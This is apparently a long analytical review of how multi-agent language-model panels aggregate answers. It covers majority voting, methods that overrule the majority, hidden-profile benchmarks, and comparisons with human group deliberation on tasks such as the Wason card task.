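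Their agents are copies of one model, each given a different wording of the same question. The rewording left the correlation between the agents' errors unchanged, so it did not make a vote more accurate. It did vary the reasoning, and they argue that the aggregator assembles correct steps from reasoning chains that a vote would discard. The system runs the aggregator on every question, including unanimous ones, and adds a refinement step meant to protect the majority's answer.

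The paper's abstract gives no counts of beneficial and harmful corrections, and it mentions no control in which the aggregator solves the question alone. Both matter because an aggregator solving from scratch can also make more beneficial corrections than harmful ones. Suppose the agents agree on 100 questions, and the aggregator, solving from scratch, is right on 97% of the questions they got right and 20% of those they got wrong.

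| Agents unanimously right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 2 | about 3 |
| 60 of 100 | 8 | about 2 |

The fresh solve slightly hurts results on the easier set. On the harder set, its result seems paradoxical, even though it was done without the agents' reasoning. The system's overall scores, such as 73.2% on 198 graduate-level science questions and 91.1% on 90 competition problems, don't resolve this because they combine all kinds of questions.

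Farmanfarmaian's negative result doesn't refute the claim, because his model was small and read shortened solutions, whereas Fadnavis and colleagues attribute their gain to complete ones. Hao and colleagues found only 5.6% accuracy when all four peers were wrong, but those peers gave no reasoning, so that result doesn't refute the claim either. An experiment would settle the question if it ran the aggregator and a fresh solve on the same unanimous questions, then counted how many wrong answers each corrects and how many right answers each makes wrong.

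### Questions that no agent can answer alone

Giving each agent only part of the evidence rules out most of the rival explanations in advance. The social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this design, called a hidden profile, in the 1980s to study groups of people. The facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the facts that favour the right one are divided among the members.

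Suppose three agents choose between two job candidates, A and C, and every advantage counts equally.

| Fact | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has managed a large team | knows | knows | knows |
| A speaks three languages | knows | knows | knows |
| C has run a similar project | knows | | |
| C has excellent references | | knows | |
| C knows the software | | | knows |

Each of the three agents sees the same two facts favoring A and a different fact favoring C, so if they vote before sharing these facts, all three choose A. Together, the facts favor C by three to two. If agent 1 shares its fact about C, the other two see a tie. If agent 2 then does the same, only agent 3 sees C ahead. All three agents have to share their facts about C before every agent can see that C is better.

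No agent reasoned badly here, since A was the best choice given the facts each one had. Answering again alone doesn't help, because each agent still lacks the same facts. A recovery is therefore good evidence that information moved between agents. It is weaker evidence of joint reasoning, since one agent that has all the facts can work out the answer by itself. The accuracy of such an agent also provides a natural ceiling for this design.

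People often fail at such tasks. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis, which found that when information is split among members, groups spend much more of their discussion on facts everyone already knows than on facts only some members know. It also found that these groups choose the right option far less often than groups whose members all have full information.

### HiddenBench

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) turned the design into HiddenBench, a test for language models with 65 tasks. They wrote three tasks by hand, adapted five from studies with people, and had GPT-4.1 generate another 200. They kept 57 of these, on which GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share.

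In one of the handwritten tasks, four agents must choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City lies across a bridge, that East Town lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire has blocked the truck. The right choice is North Hill, which also has a driveway. Neither the river nor the dam is alarming by itself, so the agents must work out what the facts mean together as well as gather them.

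| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8–22%, depending on the model | 30.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (the best), 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |

The last column gives accuracy without discussion. Discussion helped most models, but even the best group scored 31 points lower than one copy of the same model with all the facts. These figures average over agents, some of which were right before the discussion began, so they are not emergent recovery rates.

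To find out where the groups failed, Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks.

| Kind of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and objections for two rounds, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent states everything it knows at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

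Agents could use the facts once they had them, but they mostly failed to mention them. In the third arrangement, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents were not told that their information differed. Asking agents to share everything was less effective than making them do it. GPT-4.1 groups that were asked to share everything reached only 46.7% on the three handwritten tasks.

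The size of these gains is doubtful because the starting scores are oddly low. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark but only 17.3% on these 18 tasks, 15 of which were chosen at random. Either the sample was unusually hard or something else about the runs differed. Even with a starting score of 55%, a rise to 98% would be large.

Larger groups did worse. Discussion raised groups of three from 16.7% to 51.4%, but groups of seven only from 1.7% to 2.3%. The tasks differed between group sizes, but the pattern makes sense because in larger groups more agents share the same misleading facts and the decisive facts are spread across more agents.

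### Scepticism and openness in newer models

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) repeated the hidden-profile test with newer models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property. A group succeeded if most of its votes went to the better option. Each model went through 400 episodes. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time, and the other Claude models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, whichever model it ran.

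If four agents voted by tossing coins, the better option would get at least three votes in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. Most of the models outside Mythos 5's range therefore did little or no better than coin tossing, and those near 17% did worse because the shared facts favored the worse option. With only two options, a group can also succeed by abandoning its first choice for a bad reason. A useful control would be to run the same discussions without the decisive facts and count how often groups still change sides.

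The same report also tests the opposite weakness. An agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the agent. The reports overlap, so the lies eventually contradict what honest scouts say. As the lying rate was increased, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

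Anthropic argues that making agents generally more sceptical would make them less likely to follow the liar in one test, but more likely to dismiss the lone colleague in the other, whose unique fact would change the decision. Making them generally more open would have the opposite effect. Anthropic suggests that trust should depend on circumstances, as when a court discounts a witness who has an interest in the case but still protects a lone witness.

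The argument is plausible, but the two tests do not demonstrate the trade-off. Anthropic compared different models and did not report varying how sceptical any one model was, and Mythos 5 did well on both tests. HiddenBench comes closer to varying scepticism directly. When Li and colleagues told one of four agents to argue against the others, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2% for GPT-4.1, whose agents had been agreeing too soon. It fell from 88.9% to 30.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the dissent disrupted agents that were already sharing their facts.

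### Before calling a recovery emergent

For ordinary questions, where every agent sees the same material, an investigator can work through the following steps:

1. **Clean the first answers.** Score them by two methods, repair or exclude unreadable ones, and let agents reason before they answer. Do this before looking at the final answers, and treat recovered and unrecovered questions alike.
2. **Subtract luck.** Calculate the expected number of chance recoveries from the unused options, or repeat the none-correct questions without options.
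3. **Run the fresh solve.** Repeat each none-correct question several times with no access to earlier answers, using the same model, tools and token limit. For a discussion, re-ask every agent, and record both how often the vote is right and how often at least one agent is.
4. **Add a placebo.** Show the model solutions to unrelated questions of similar length, to separate the effect of their content from that of a longer prompt.
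5. **Remove messages one at a time.** Only the recoveries that exceed the fresh-solve rate call for this. Repeat each removal, then confirm the apparent successes in new runs.
6. **Count the damage.** Apply the same procedure to questions on which the agents were unanimously right, since a method that reopens every agreement will also spoil some.

A hidden-profile test replaces the third step with two comparisons, one with a single agent that has all the facts and one with a group whose members don't share their decisive facts.

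The result to report is the difference between the panel and the fresh solve on the same questions. Suppose no model initially answers any of 200 questions correctly. The panel then recovers 40 of them, and a fresh solve gets 27 right, including 15 that the panel also recovered. The panel's emergent recovery rate is 20%, but its advantage over the fresh solve is only 6.5 points. Only the panel solved 25 of the questions and only the fresh solve solved 12, a difference for which McNemar's test gives p = 0.047.

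## Judging a method that overrules the majority

A method can recover a minority-correct case only by overruling the majority, and sometimes it will overrule a majority that was right. Suppose three agents split two to one, and either the pair or the lone agent is right. Reporting the lone agent's answer then either gains a right answer or loses one, so overruling improves accuracy only if it is correct more than half the time.

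*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) uses the same net gain formula as He and colleagues, but separately counts overrulings that replace one wrong answer with another, which don't affect accuracy. Out of 100 overrulings, a method could gain 40 correct answers, lose 30 and swap 30 wrong answers for other wrong ones, and still raise accuracy. The break-even point of one half therefore applies only to overrulings that gain or lose a correct answer, and precision has to be calculated from those.

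The rule also assumes that losing a correct answer does as much harm as gaining one does good. If the harm is w times the good, precision must exceed w/(1 + w), which is 75% when w is 3.

### Always siding with the minority

He and colleagues count 175 answers gained and 511 lost by always siding with the minority, a net loss of 19.2 points. The 511 include any splits in which both sides were wrong.

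The published totals suggest that both sides were wrong in some of the GSM8K splits. The vote was right on 97 of 137 questions. If the majority had been right in all 60 splits where the minority was wrong, only 37 right answers would be left for the 61 questions without a two-to-one split. The vote would then have been right on 79% of the split questions but only 61% of the others, even though agreement usually means that a question is easy. This isn't proof, because on WinoGrande, where one side must be right, the vote was also right slightly more often on split questions (86%) than on unanimous ones (84%).

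The totals also limit how many of the 511 can be harmless. Even if the vote was right on every question without a two-to-one split, the majority must have been right in at least 269 splits across the six tests. Always siding with the minority therefore loses at least 94 more correct answers than it gains, a drop of at least 5.4 points. The rule is still bad, but the published loss may be several times too large.

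### When the ranking reverses

How much an overruling method helps depends on how often a minority of agents has the right answer. Suppose three methods are tried on two tests of 1,000 questions each, and each test has 100 questions that no agent gets right. The last two columns show how many correct answers each method gains or loses compared with a plain vote.

| Method | Minority recovery rate | Breakage rate | 50 right minorities, 850 right majorities | 200 right minorities, 700 right majorities |
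|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 2% | +3 | +66 |
| Y | 40% | 8% | −48 | +24 |
| Z | 70% | 8% | −33 | +84 |

X and Y recover the same share of right minorities, so X beats Y on every test. But Y and the plain vote change places, with Y doing worse on the first test and better on the second. Two overruling methods can change places only if their recovery rates differ too. Z does worse than X on the first test and better on the second, because its extra recoveries outweigh its extra breakage once there is more than one right minority for every five right majorities.

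A method that looks best on a difficult benchmark can lower accuracy in everyday use, where the majority is usually right. An investigator can check this by measuring how often the method corrects a wrong majority and how often it overturns a right one, then weighting these rates by how often the majority is expected to be wrong or right in practice. This estimate may be off if the rates differ on everyday questions.

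### Minority Sentinel

He and colleagues built a classifier, Minority Sentinel, to decide when to overrule a two-to-one vote at the end of a debate. It doesn't try to solve the question. Instead it uses 22 features of the debate log:

- Ten describe the course of the debate, such as whether the lone agent kept its position in every round, how often each side introduced new arguments, and how often the agents endorsed each side's reasoning.
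- Four describe the votes, such as the number of different answers in round 0.
- Eight come from GPT-4o, which reads both sides' reasoning without the answer key. It grades each side from 1 to 5, notes new evidence and logical gaps, and counts agents that switched without giving a substantive reason.

Two of the four voting features can't help because, in a two-to-one split, the margin is always one vote and the number of final answers is always two. This may be why removing all four features hardly changed the result.

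The classifier is a gradient-boosted model, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the earlier trees' errors. It estimates the probability that the minority is right. He and colleagues trained it on four fifths of the splits and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until every split had a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.

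The method overrules the vote when this probability exceeds a threshold. For each test, He and colleagues tried every threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01. They kept the one with the highest net gain among those that preserved at least 95% of the majority's right answers.

| Test | Threshold | Right minorities | Recovered | Right majorities lost | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
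| ARC-Challenge | 0.85 | 14 | 5 | 0 | +5.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.88 | 54 | 3 | 2 | +0.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.60 | 16 | 11 | 0 | +8.0 |
| MMLU-STEM | 0.76 | 49 | 16 | 7 | +1.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.87 | 21 | 3 | 0 | +1.4 |
| WinoGrande | 0.94 | 21 | 1 | 0 | +0.3 |
| All | – | 175 | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |

Minority Sentinel overruled the majority 48 times and was right 39 times, a precision of 81%. Its net gain was 1.71 points out of a possible 10. It did best on GSM8K, where a lone agent can point to a specific arithmetic error. CommonsenseQA had the most cases in which the minority was right, but the classifier recovered only 3 of those 54, probably because several answers to a common-sense question can sound reasonable.

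The method keeps most of its gain without GPT-4o's grades, recovering 32 answers and losing 7, for a net gain of 25. Removing the features that describe the course of the debate hurt more. The method then recovered 35 answers but lost 15, for a net gain of 20.

In six of the nine wrong overrulings, the lone agent was GPT-4o-mini, which had been instructed to resist changing its answer. The classifier uses persistence as one of its signals, so this instruction may have made wrong answers look like principled dissent. Changing the agents' instructions would probably require retraining the classifier.

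### Thresholds chosen on the test

The classifier's predictions came from held-out questions, but He and colleagues chose each threshold on the same predictions that they used to report the result. With 91 possible thresholds and as few as 14 questions in a test where the minority was right, some of the gain is probably luck, and they acknowledge this risk of overfitting.

With one threshold for all six tests, the best net gain falls from 1.71 to 1.08 points, or from 30 answers to 19. That threshold was the best of the 91 on these data, so the gain on new questions could be smaller still. But any single threshold from 0.61 to 0.95 gave a positive gain, which suggests that the features carry some information.

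Two other results are weaker evidence than they seem. The gain was positive on all six tests, but the classifier overrules almost nothing at thresholds near the top of the range, so the search could nearly always find one that did no harm. The gain was also positive with 20 random seeds, but every run used the same 686 splits. A better check would be to choose the threshold on the training questions alone and apply it unchanged to the held-out ones.

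### Why the judge model lost

He and colleagues also had GPT-4o read each debate and decide the answer directly. It correctly sided with the minority 70 times, almost twice as often as the classifier, but wrongly overruled the majority 94 times. Its precision was 43%, and the panel lost 1.37 points.

The paper attributes the judge's failure to beat the vote to blind spots it shares with the debating models. That is plausible, but the judge also had no confidence threshold for overruling the majority. The classifier produced no gain at thresholds below 0.61, so it too would have failed to beat the vote at 0.5, which would be the break-even threshold if its probabilities were accurate. A fairer comparison would have the judge state its confidence and then tune a threshold for it, as was done for the classifier.

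The judge's loss may also be overstated. If neither side was right in 24 of its 94 wrong overrulings, it broke even.

If the paper's count of 511 right majorities is correct, these data had 34 right minorities for every 100 right majorities. If both methods kept their rates, the judge would overtake the classifier only once that number reached about 94.

### Auditing the point where reasoning diverges

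If all agents are equally accurate and their errors are independent, no rule that uses only their answers can beat a plain vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves this, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) extends the result to two-option questions on which equally accurate models make errors that share a common cause. To do better, a method needs more information, such as the agents' reasoning or past accuracy.

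AgentAuditor, the method in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, chooses an answer by comparing the agents' reasoning. Software splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, producing a tree that forks wherever the agents diverge. At each fork, an auditor model reads the steps that led there and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the better-supported branch. It continues along that branch until it reaches an answer. In a published example about ordering pizza, the auditor rejects one branch for mixing up quantities from different pizza sizes and another for counting a guest the problem never mentions.

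The researchers also trained the auditor not to follow the majority. The training used pairs of branches, one leading to the right answer and one to a wrong answer. The right branch was only sometimes the more popular one, so popularity wasn't a reliable way to identify it.

The last column below gives a threshold calculated from the published rates. Among questions where either the majority or a minority is right, the method beats a majority vote if the share where the minority is right exceeds this threshold.

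| Method and test | Right majorities kept | Right minorities recovered | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentAuditor, GSM8K | 97.3% | 65.4% | 4% |
| AgentAuditor, AMC (competition maths) | 91.7% | 81.8% | 9% |
| Judge model, GSM8K | 89.6% | 6.7% | 61% |
| Judge model, AMC | 83.3% | 72.7% | 19% |
| Fresh solve, GSM8K | 76.9% | 34.7% | 40% |

AgentAuditor's GSM8K percentages are consistent with keeping 143 of 147 correct majority answers and recovering 66 of 101 correct minority answers. With 66 answers recovered and 4 lost, the net gain would be 62 answers, or 4.7 points on the test's 1,319 problems, which fits the gains of 2.9 to 5.5 points the paper reports over majority voting. The AMC percentages are consistent with 11 of 12 and 9 of 11, respectively, so they may be based on only 23 questions.

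The auditor also uses fewer tokens than the judge, 973 per question compared with 1,762. However, its advantage over a vote shrinks as the agents improve. On GSM8K, it gained 3.3 to 4.1 points over a vote among copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with Qwen2.5-7B. Both models are far weaker than current ones.

### A synthesis model that reads everything

PoTRE, Kankariya and Arık's system, leaves the decision to the synthesis model. On short-answer questions, the model reads the four answers with their reasoning and selects one. On visual puzzles, it also checks whether a proposed solution fits the puzzle's examples.

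The synthesis model recovered 22% to 41% of outvoted right answers. It did much worse when all four answers differed. With Gemini 3 Flash, one of the four was right on 20.7% of such questions, but the synthesis model was right on only 5.8%, about the same as picking at random. Kankariya and Arık suggest that the model needs some agreement among the answers as a point of comparison.

The paper's published "net" gain leaves out breakage, but its other figures allow a rough estimate for Gemini 3 Flash. At least one procedure was right on 1,199 questions, and the final answer was right on 995. Of the 204 questions that the synthesis model missed, 114 had the right answer in an outvoted minority and about 31 had four different answers. On the remaining 59 or so, the right answer led or tied for the lead, and the model rejected it.

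The synthesis model recovered 56 outvoted answers, so its gains and losses roughly cancel. Any advantage over a vote on the same four answers would have to come from breaking ties well. The estimate is uncertain because the paper's tables give different counts of the questions that received three or more different answers, 529 in one and 904 in another.

### Surprisingly popular answers

In 2017 Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to find the right answer in a crowd when only a minority gives it. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes, but the average prediction is that 75% will. "No" gets 35% of the answers when people predicted 25%, so the method picks "no", which is right. The method works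 because people who know the right answer often know that the mistake is common.

Ai and colleagues adapted the surprisingly popular rule to language models without asking the models for predictions. Instead, they estimate how often each model gives the same answer as another, using many questions and no answer key. They prove that in this setting the rule gives the right answer a smaller average lead than a plain vote does. Good models tend to agree because they are right, but the rule discounts their agreement because it is predictable.

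Their alternative, Inverse Surprising Popularity, reverses the adjustment. It calculates how many votes each answer would be expected to get if the other models had answered differently, so agreement between models that usually agree counts for more. In their example, two models are always right and two guess between two options. When both guessers choose the wrong answer, the vote is tied. The surprisingly popular rule then picks the wrong answer, while the inverse rule picks the right one.

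Working the formula through shows that the inverse rule is a weighted vote. For a question with K options, the weight of model j is

$$w_j = 1+\frac{1}{K-1}\times\text{average of } c_{ij} \text{ over the other models},\qquad c_{ij}=\frac{Kp_{ij}-1}{K-1}$$

where p_ij is how often models i and j give the same answer. The value c_ij is 0 if they agree only as often as chance and 1 if they always agree. Weights therefore lie between 1 and 2 with two options, and between 1 and 1⅓ with four.

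The main experiments all use panels of four models. With these weights, one model can't outweigh two or three others, so the inverse rule can only break ties. With two options, a panel needs at least nine members before the rule can overrule a majority. On MMLU, a four-option exam, the rule scored 90.0% against 89.3% for a plain vote, but the gain came from better tie-breaking, not from recovering outvoted answers.

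Ai and colleagues also weight votes by accuracy, which can recover a minority even in a small panel. A model with accuracy x gets the weight

$$\ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

With four options, a model that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 3.30, so it can outvote two models that are each right 60% of the time, whose combined weight is 3.01. These weights are the best possible if errors are independent and the accuracies are known. Without an answer key, Ai and colleagues estimate the accuracies from how often the models agree, so models that make the same mistakes could receive too much weight.

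### Passing votes on

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, let uncertain voters delegate their votes. They drew 128 answers to each MMLU-Pro question from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group backs its most common answer. If its eight answers agree, it keeps its whole vote. If they are scattered, it passes most of its vote to groups with similar written reasoning. Those groups keep part of what they receive and pass on the rest, until all the voting weight is assigned to answers.

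Suppose k groups back answer A and a smaller number m back answer B, with n groups in total. Groups on each side keep a share α of their vote, and a fraction λ of what they pass on goes to the other side. If all groups on a side behave alike, B wins exactly when

$$n\left(\frac{1-\alpha_A}{\alpha_A}\lambda_A-\frac{1-\alpha_B}{\alpha_B}\lambda_B\right)>k-m$$

On one philosophy question, ten groups backed a wrong answer and six backed the right one. The wrong groups kept 28.7% of their votes and sent 53.4% of the rest to the other side, while the right groups kept 32.7% and sent 48.1% of the rest. The left side is about 5.4, more than the four-vote margin, so the minority won. Its six groups had used similar reasoning, while the ten had reached their answer through unrelated reasoning.

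The condition does not depend on which answer is right. On an engineering question that split seven to seven, the groups with the wrong answer were more consistent, and delegation selected their answer.

A more precise method is not always better, because it may intervene less often. Delegation scored 42.2% on 12,032 questions, compared with 40.7% for a vote among the groups. On the 8,099 questions without a large majority, it gained 366 correct answers and lost 185, a precision of 66%. A variant that measured the variety of reasoning within each group had a precision of 83% but intervened less often. It gained 187 correct answers and lost 39, for a net gain of 148 instead of 181.

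The comparison favours delegation because Sakai and colleagues counted every tied vote as wrong. In some of the 366 gains, delegation only broke a tie, as in an eight-to-eight split they describe. Their baselines also don't include a vote among all 128 answers, which would use the same data and rarely tie.

Several attempts to improve the method failed:

- Sakai and colleagues had the model estimate whether its own answers were true. The quarter of groups with the highest estimates were right 32.1% of the time, less often than the average group (35.4%).
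- They tried sending more votes to groups that seemed more reliable. None of these versions beat the simple one, and 11 of the 25 combinations they tested did significantly worse.
- In a pilot on 100 questions, they tried to choose automatically between variants of the method. One approach gained three questions over a vote, no more than the best single variant, and the other gained two. A perfect choice would have gained six.

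### The best single model and more samples

A method that overrules the majority also has to beat the panel's best member. Ma and Zhang made this comparison on 150 competition maths problems. They took a vote over 16 answers from one model and overruled it when enough of a second model's eight answers agreed on a different one.

With DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B as the first model and Qwen3-30B as the second, the method overruled the first model's majority when at least five of the second model's eight answers matched. This raised accuracy from 69.6% to 83.6%. But a vote over Qwen3-30B's eight answers alone scored 84.0%, so the smaller model's 16 answers used extra compute without measurably improving accuracy.

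| Method and test | With the method | Simple alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and Zhang, small model corrected by Qwen3-30B | 83.6% | 84.0% (Qwen3-30B alone, eight answers) |
| Ai and colleagues, estimated accuracy weights on MMLU | 90.4% | 91.0% (best single model) |
| Kankariya and Arık, Gemini 3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam | 49.9% | 48.4% (best single procedure), 46.0% (vote over 16 answers) |
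| Kankariya and Arık, Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 78.3% | 80.0% (vote over 16 answers) |

On Humanity's Last Exam, PoTRE beat its best single procedure by 38 questions out of 2,500. That procedure is already a small ensemble, since it generates eight candidate solutions and has a judge model choose among them. The complete system uses about 15 times as many tokens as a single answer, so the vote over 16 answers is a reasonable comparison.

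He and colleagues compare Minority Sentinel with five baselines, but none is a single model. Their net gain of 1.7 points therefore doesn't show that the panel was worth running. They already call GPT-4o to grade the arguments in every split, so GPT-4o's own answers to the questions would be an obvious baseline.

More samples don't help indefinitely. In the statistical model used by *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, each voter's answer depends partly on a hidden factor that all voters share. If each is wrong with probability e, and the hidden scores behind their answers have correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited panel is

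$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters that are wrong 30% of the time and have a correlation of 0.4, the error rate never falls below about 20%.

Ma and Zhang found a similar limit in practice. When the vote over 16 answers was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time, so even a perfect judge could not have corrected most of the errors. They also collected eight more answers from the same model and required five of them to overrule the vote. This changed the result in only 1% of cases and raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

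Having the same model write programs worked better. When at least six of eight programs had to agree, they corrected 2.6 answers per 100 questions and made no correct answers wrong. In a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, Ma and Zhang either ran the programs or had the model predict their output. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions never overruled the vote. The gain came from only five distinct questions, but it suggests that running a calculation can provide information that more answers from the same model don't.

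## How AI groups compare with human groups

Irving Janis developed the idea of groupthink from histories of American foreign policy. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, for example, President Kennedy's advisers approved a plan that some of them privately doubted. Janis argued that the risk of groupthink is greatest when a close-knit, poorly organised group faces a stressful decision. The table compares these conditions with those in a panel of models.

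| Janis's condition | In a panel of models |
|---|---|
| Members value belonging to the group | No known counterpart, though a prompt can tell agents to cooperate |
| The group has no contact with outside information or critics | True of any panel without search, tools or an outside check |
| The leader makes a preference known early | True if the agents read a coordinator's answer before giving their own |
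| No rule requires a methodical review of the options | Depends on the prompts and the software |
| Members have similar backgrounds and outlooks | True of copies of one model, and partly true of models trained on similar text |
| An outside threat causes stress, and nobody expects to find a better plan than the leader's | A prompt can describe a threat, but it may not have an effect like stress |
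| Recent failures or a moral dilemma have lowered members' confidence | A prompt can describe these too, with equally uncertain effects |

Janis's conditions for groupthink that concern organisation fit an AI panel almost word for word, but those that concern feelings and loyalty do not. The symptoms he listed, such as self-censorship, are also hard to apply. An agent censors itself only if it holds back a view it has, which is hard to establish for a model. Even for people, laboratory tests have given the theory mixed support, and the evidence for the role of cohesion is especially weak.

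"Groupthink" is therefore a poor diagnosis for an AI panel, although Janis's list of organisational faults is a useful checklist for the panel's designer. Suppression and breakage rates can be measured without a theory of motives, in groups of people as well as in AI panels.

### When one correct member is enough

The social psychologist Patrick Laughlin spent decades comparing what people answered alone with what their group answered later. On problems with a demonstrable answer, such as those in mathematics, a single correct member often persuades the rest. On general knowledge questions, a correct member usually needs the support of at least one other. On matters of taste or judgement, the group tends to adopt the majority's view.

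In 1986 Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions that make an answer demonstrable:

- The members accept the same system of rules, such as arithmetic or logic.
- They have enough information to solve the problem.
- Those who are wrong can recognise a correct solution when somebody proposes it.
- The correct member has the ability, the time and the motivation to explain it.

These conditions also help explain why, in Kwak's experiments, Gemma 4 31B corrected most of its wrong majorities on competition maths but hardly any on questions about social norms, where no calculation can settle a disagreement.

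Human groups can beat their best members on suitable problems. In 2006 Laughlin and colleagues gave people a code-breaking puzzle in which letters stood for digits, and groups of three to five did better than the best of the same number of people working alone. The mixed teams of models that Pappu and colleagues tested never did better than their best member.

### Four cards and a rule

Most people fail the Wason card task, although its answer is easy to explain. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side.

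The right choice is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Many people choose E and 4, the two cards that the rule mentions, but the 4 can't break it, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number.

*DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) presents 500 online group discussions of this task. Each participant answered alone, discussed the problem in a text chat for a few minutes and then answered again. The share of correct individual answers rose from 11% to 33%. Other studies have found larger gains. Moshman and Geil (1998) reported that about 9% of people solved the task alone, compared with 70% of groups that discussed it.

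The best-known figure from DeliData is that in 43.8% of successful groups, no member had answered correctly when working alone. The paper's abstract describes these as groups with "a correct answer as their final solution", but its analysis counts a group as successful if at least one member was right at the end. A group of four therefore succeeds even if three members finish with the same wrong answer, which would win a vote.

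The 43.8% is also a share of successful groups, not an emergent recovery rate, but it can be used to estimate one roughly. In a sample of 100 DeliData groups, 33 had at least one member who started with the right answer. If that share holds for all 500 groups, about 165 started with a correct member and 335 without one. In 4% of all discussions, or 20 groups, the others talked a correct member out of the answer, so between 145 and 165 groups kept a correct member throughout. These make up the other 56.2% of successful groups, which leaves 113 to 129 successes among the 335 groups that started without a correct member, a rate of 34% to 38%. Because the estimate relies on a sample of 100 groups, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 55%.

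It is also unclear how much of this recovery came from discussion, because nobody asked comparable participants to reconsider alone. Some of them might have found the answer on a second attempt. The transcripts do suggest that discussion helped. In groups that found the answer even though no member started with it, 43.8% of messages dealt with reasoning, compared with 37.8% in groups where at least one member started with the right answer.

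Varied first answers may matter more than a correct one. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024), in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, found that groups with more distinct first answers improved more (p = 0.001), whether or not one of them was correct. The effect of starting with a correct answer was less certain (p = 0.079). But a member who starts with the correct answer has no room to improve, so the measure favours groups with no such member.

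In DeliData, people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer were better at keeping it than at spreading it. They convinced at least one other person in only 35% of discussions, but only 20 of the estimated 165 groups with a correct member, about 12%, talked a correct member out of the answer. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, copies of GPT-4o that were alone in having the right answer gave it up about two thirds of the time after seeing their peers' answers. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but human groups here typically seem to fail because nobody follows the correct member, while GPT-4o more often gives up the right answer.

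### The same groups, replayed with models

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) makes a closer comparison by starting people and models from the same answers. The study replayed 100 DeliData groups with one agent for each participant. Each agent received that person's first answer, an instruction to argue from it, and a reminder of it at every turn, but not the correct answer or the human discussion. Agents could write a message or pass, and the software prompted each of them for a final answer. All agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and each group was run three times in chat mode and three times in reasoning mode.

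Shao measured how often everyone in a group ended with the same cards, whether right or wrong. For the human groups, this figure depends heavily on how one counts participants who went quiet. For example, three people might agree on E and 7, while a fourth selects E and 4 at the start but never writes a message or submits a final answer.

| Scoring rule | The group in the example | Groups scored | Full agreement among people |
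|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's last recorded selection | Disagrees | 100 | 24.0% |
| Count only submitted final answers | Agrees | 98 | 52.0% |
| Count only people who wrote a message | Agrees | 100 | 57.0% |
| Use only groups in which everyone wrote a message | Left out | 45 | 51.1% |

About a fifth of the participants never wrote anything, and under the first rule a single outdated selection is enough for a group not to count as agreeing. The same groups therefore agree 24% or 57% of the time, depending on the rule. The silent participants may also explain why Karadzhov and colleagues count 1,579 participants in the full collection, 20% fewer than the 1,974 Shao counts.

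Agents stayed silent throughout a discussion only 0.2% of the time, so the fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which every person wrote something. People reached full agreement in 51.1% of these groups, compared with 85.2% for the chat mode and 95.6% for the reasoning mode. The gap from people is 34 percentage points for the chat mode (95% interval 19 to 49) and 44 for the reasoning mode (30 to 59).

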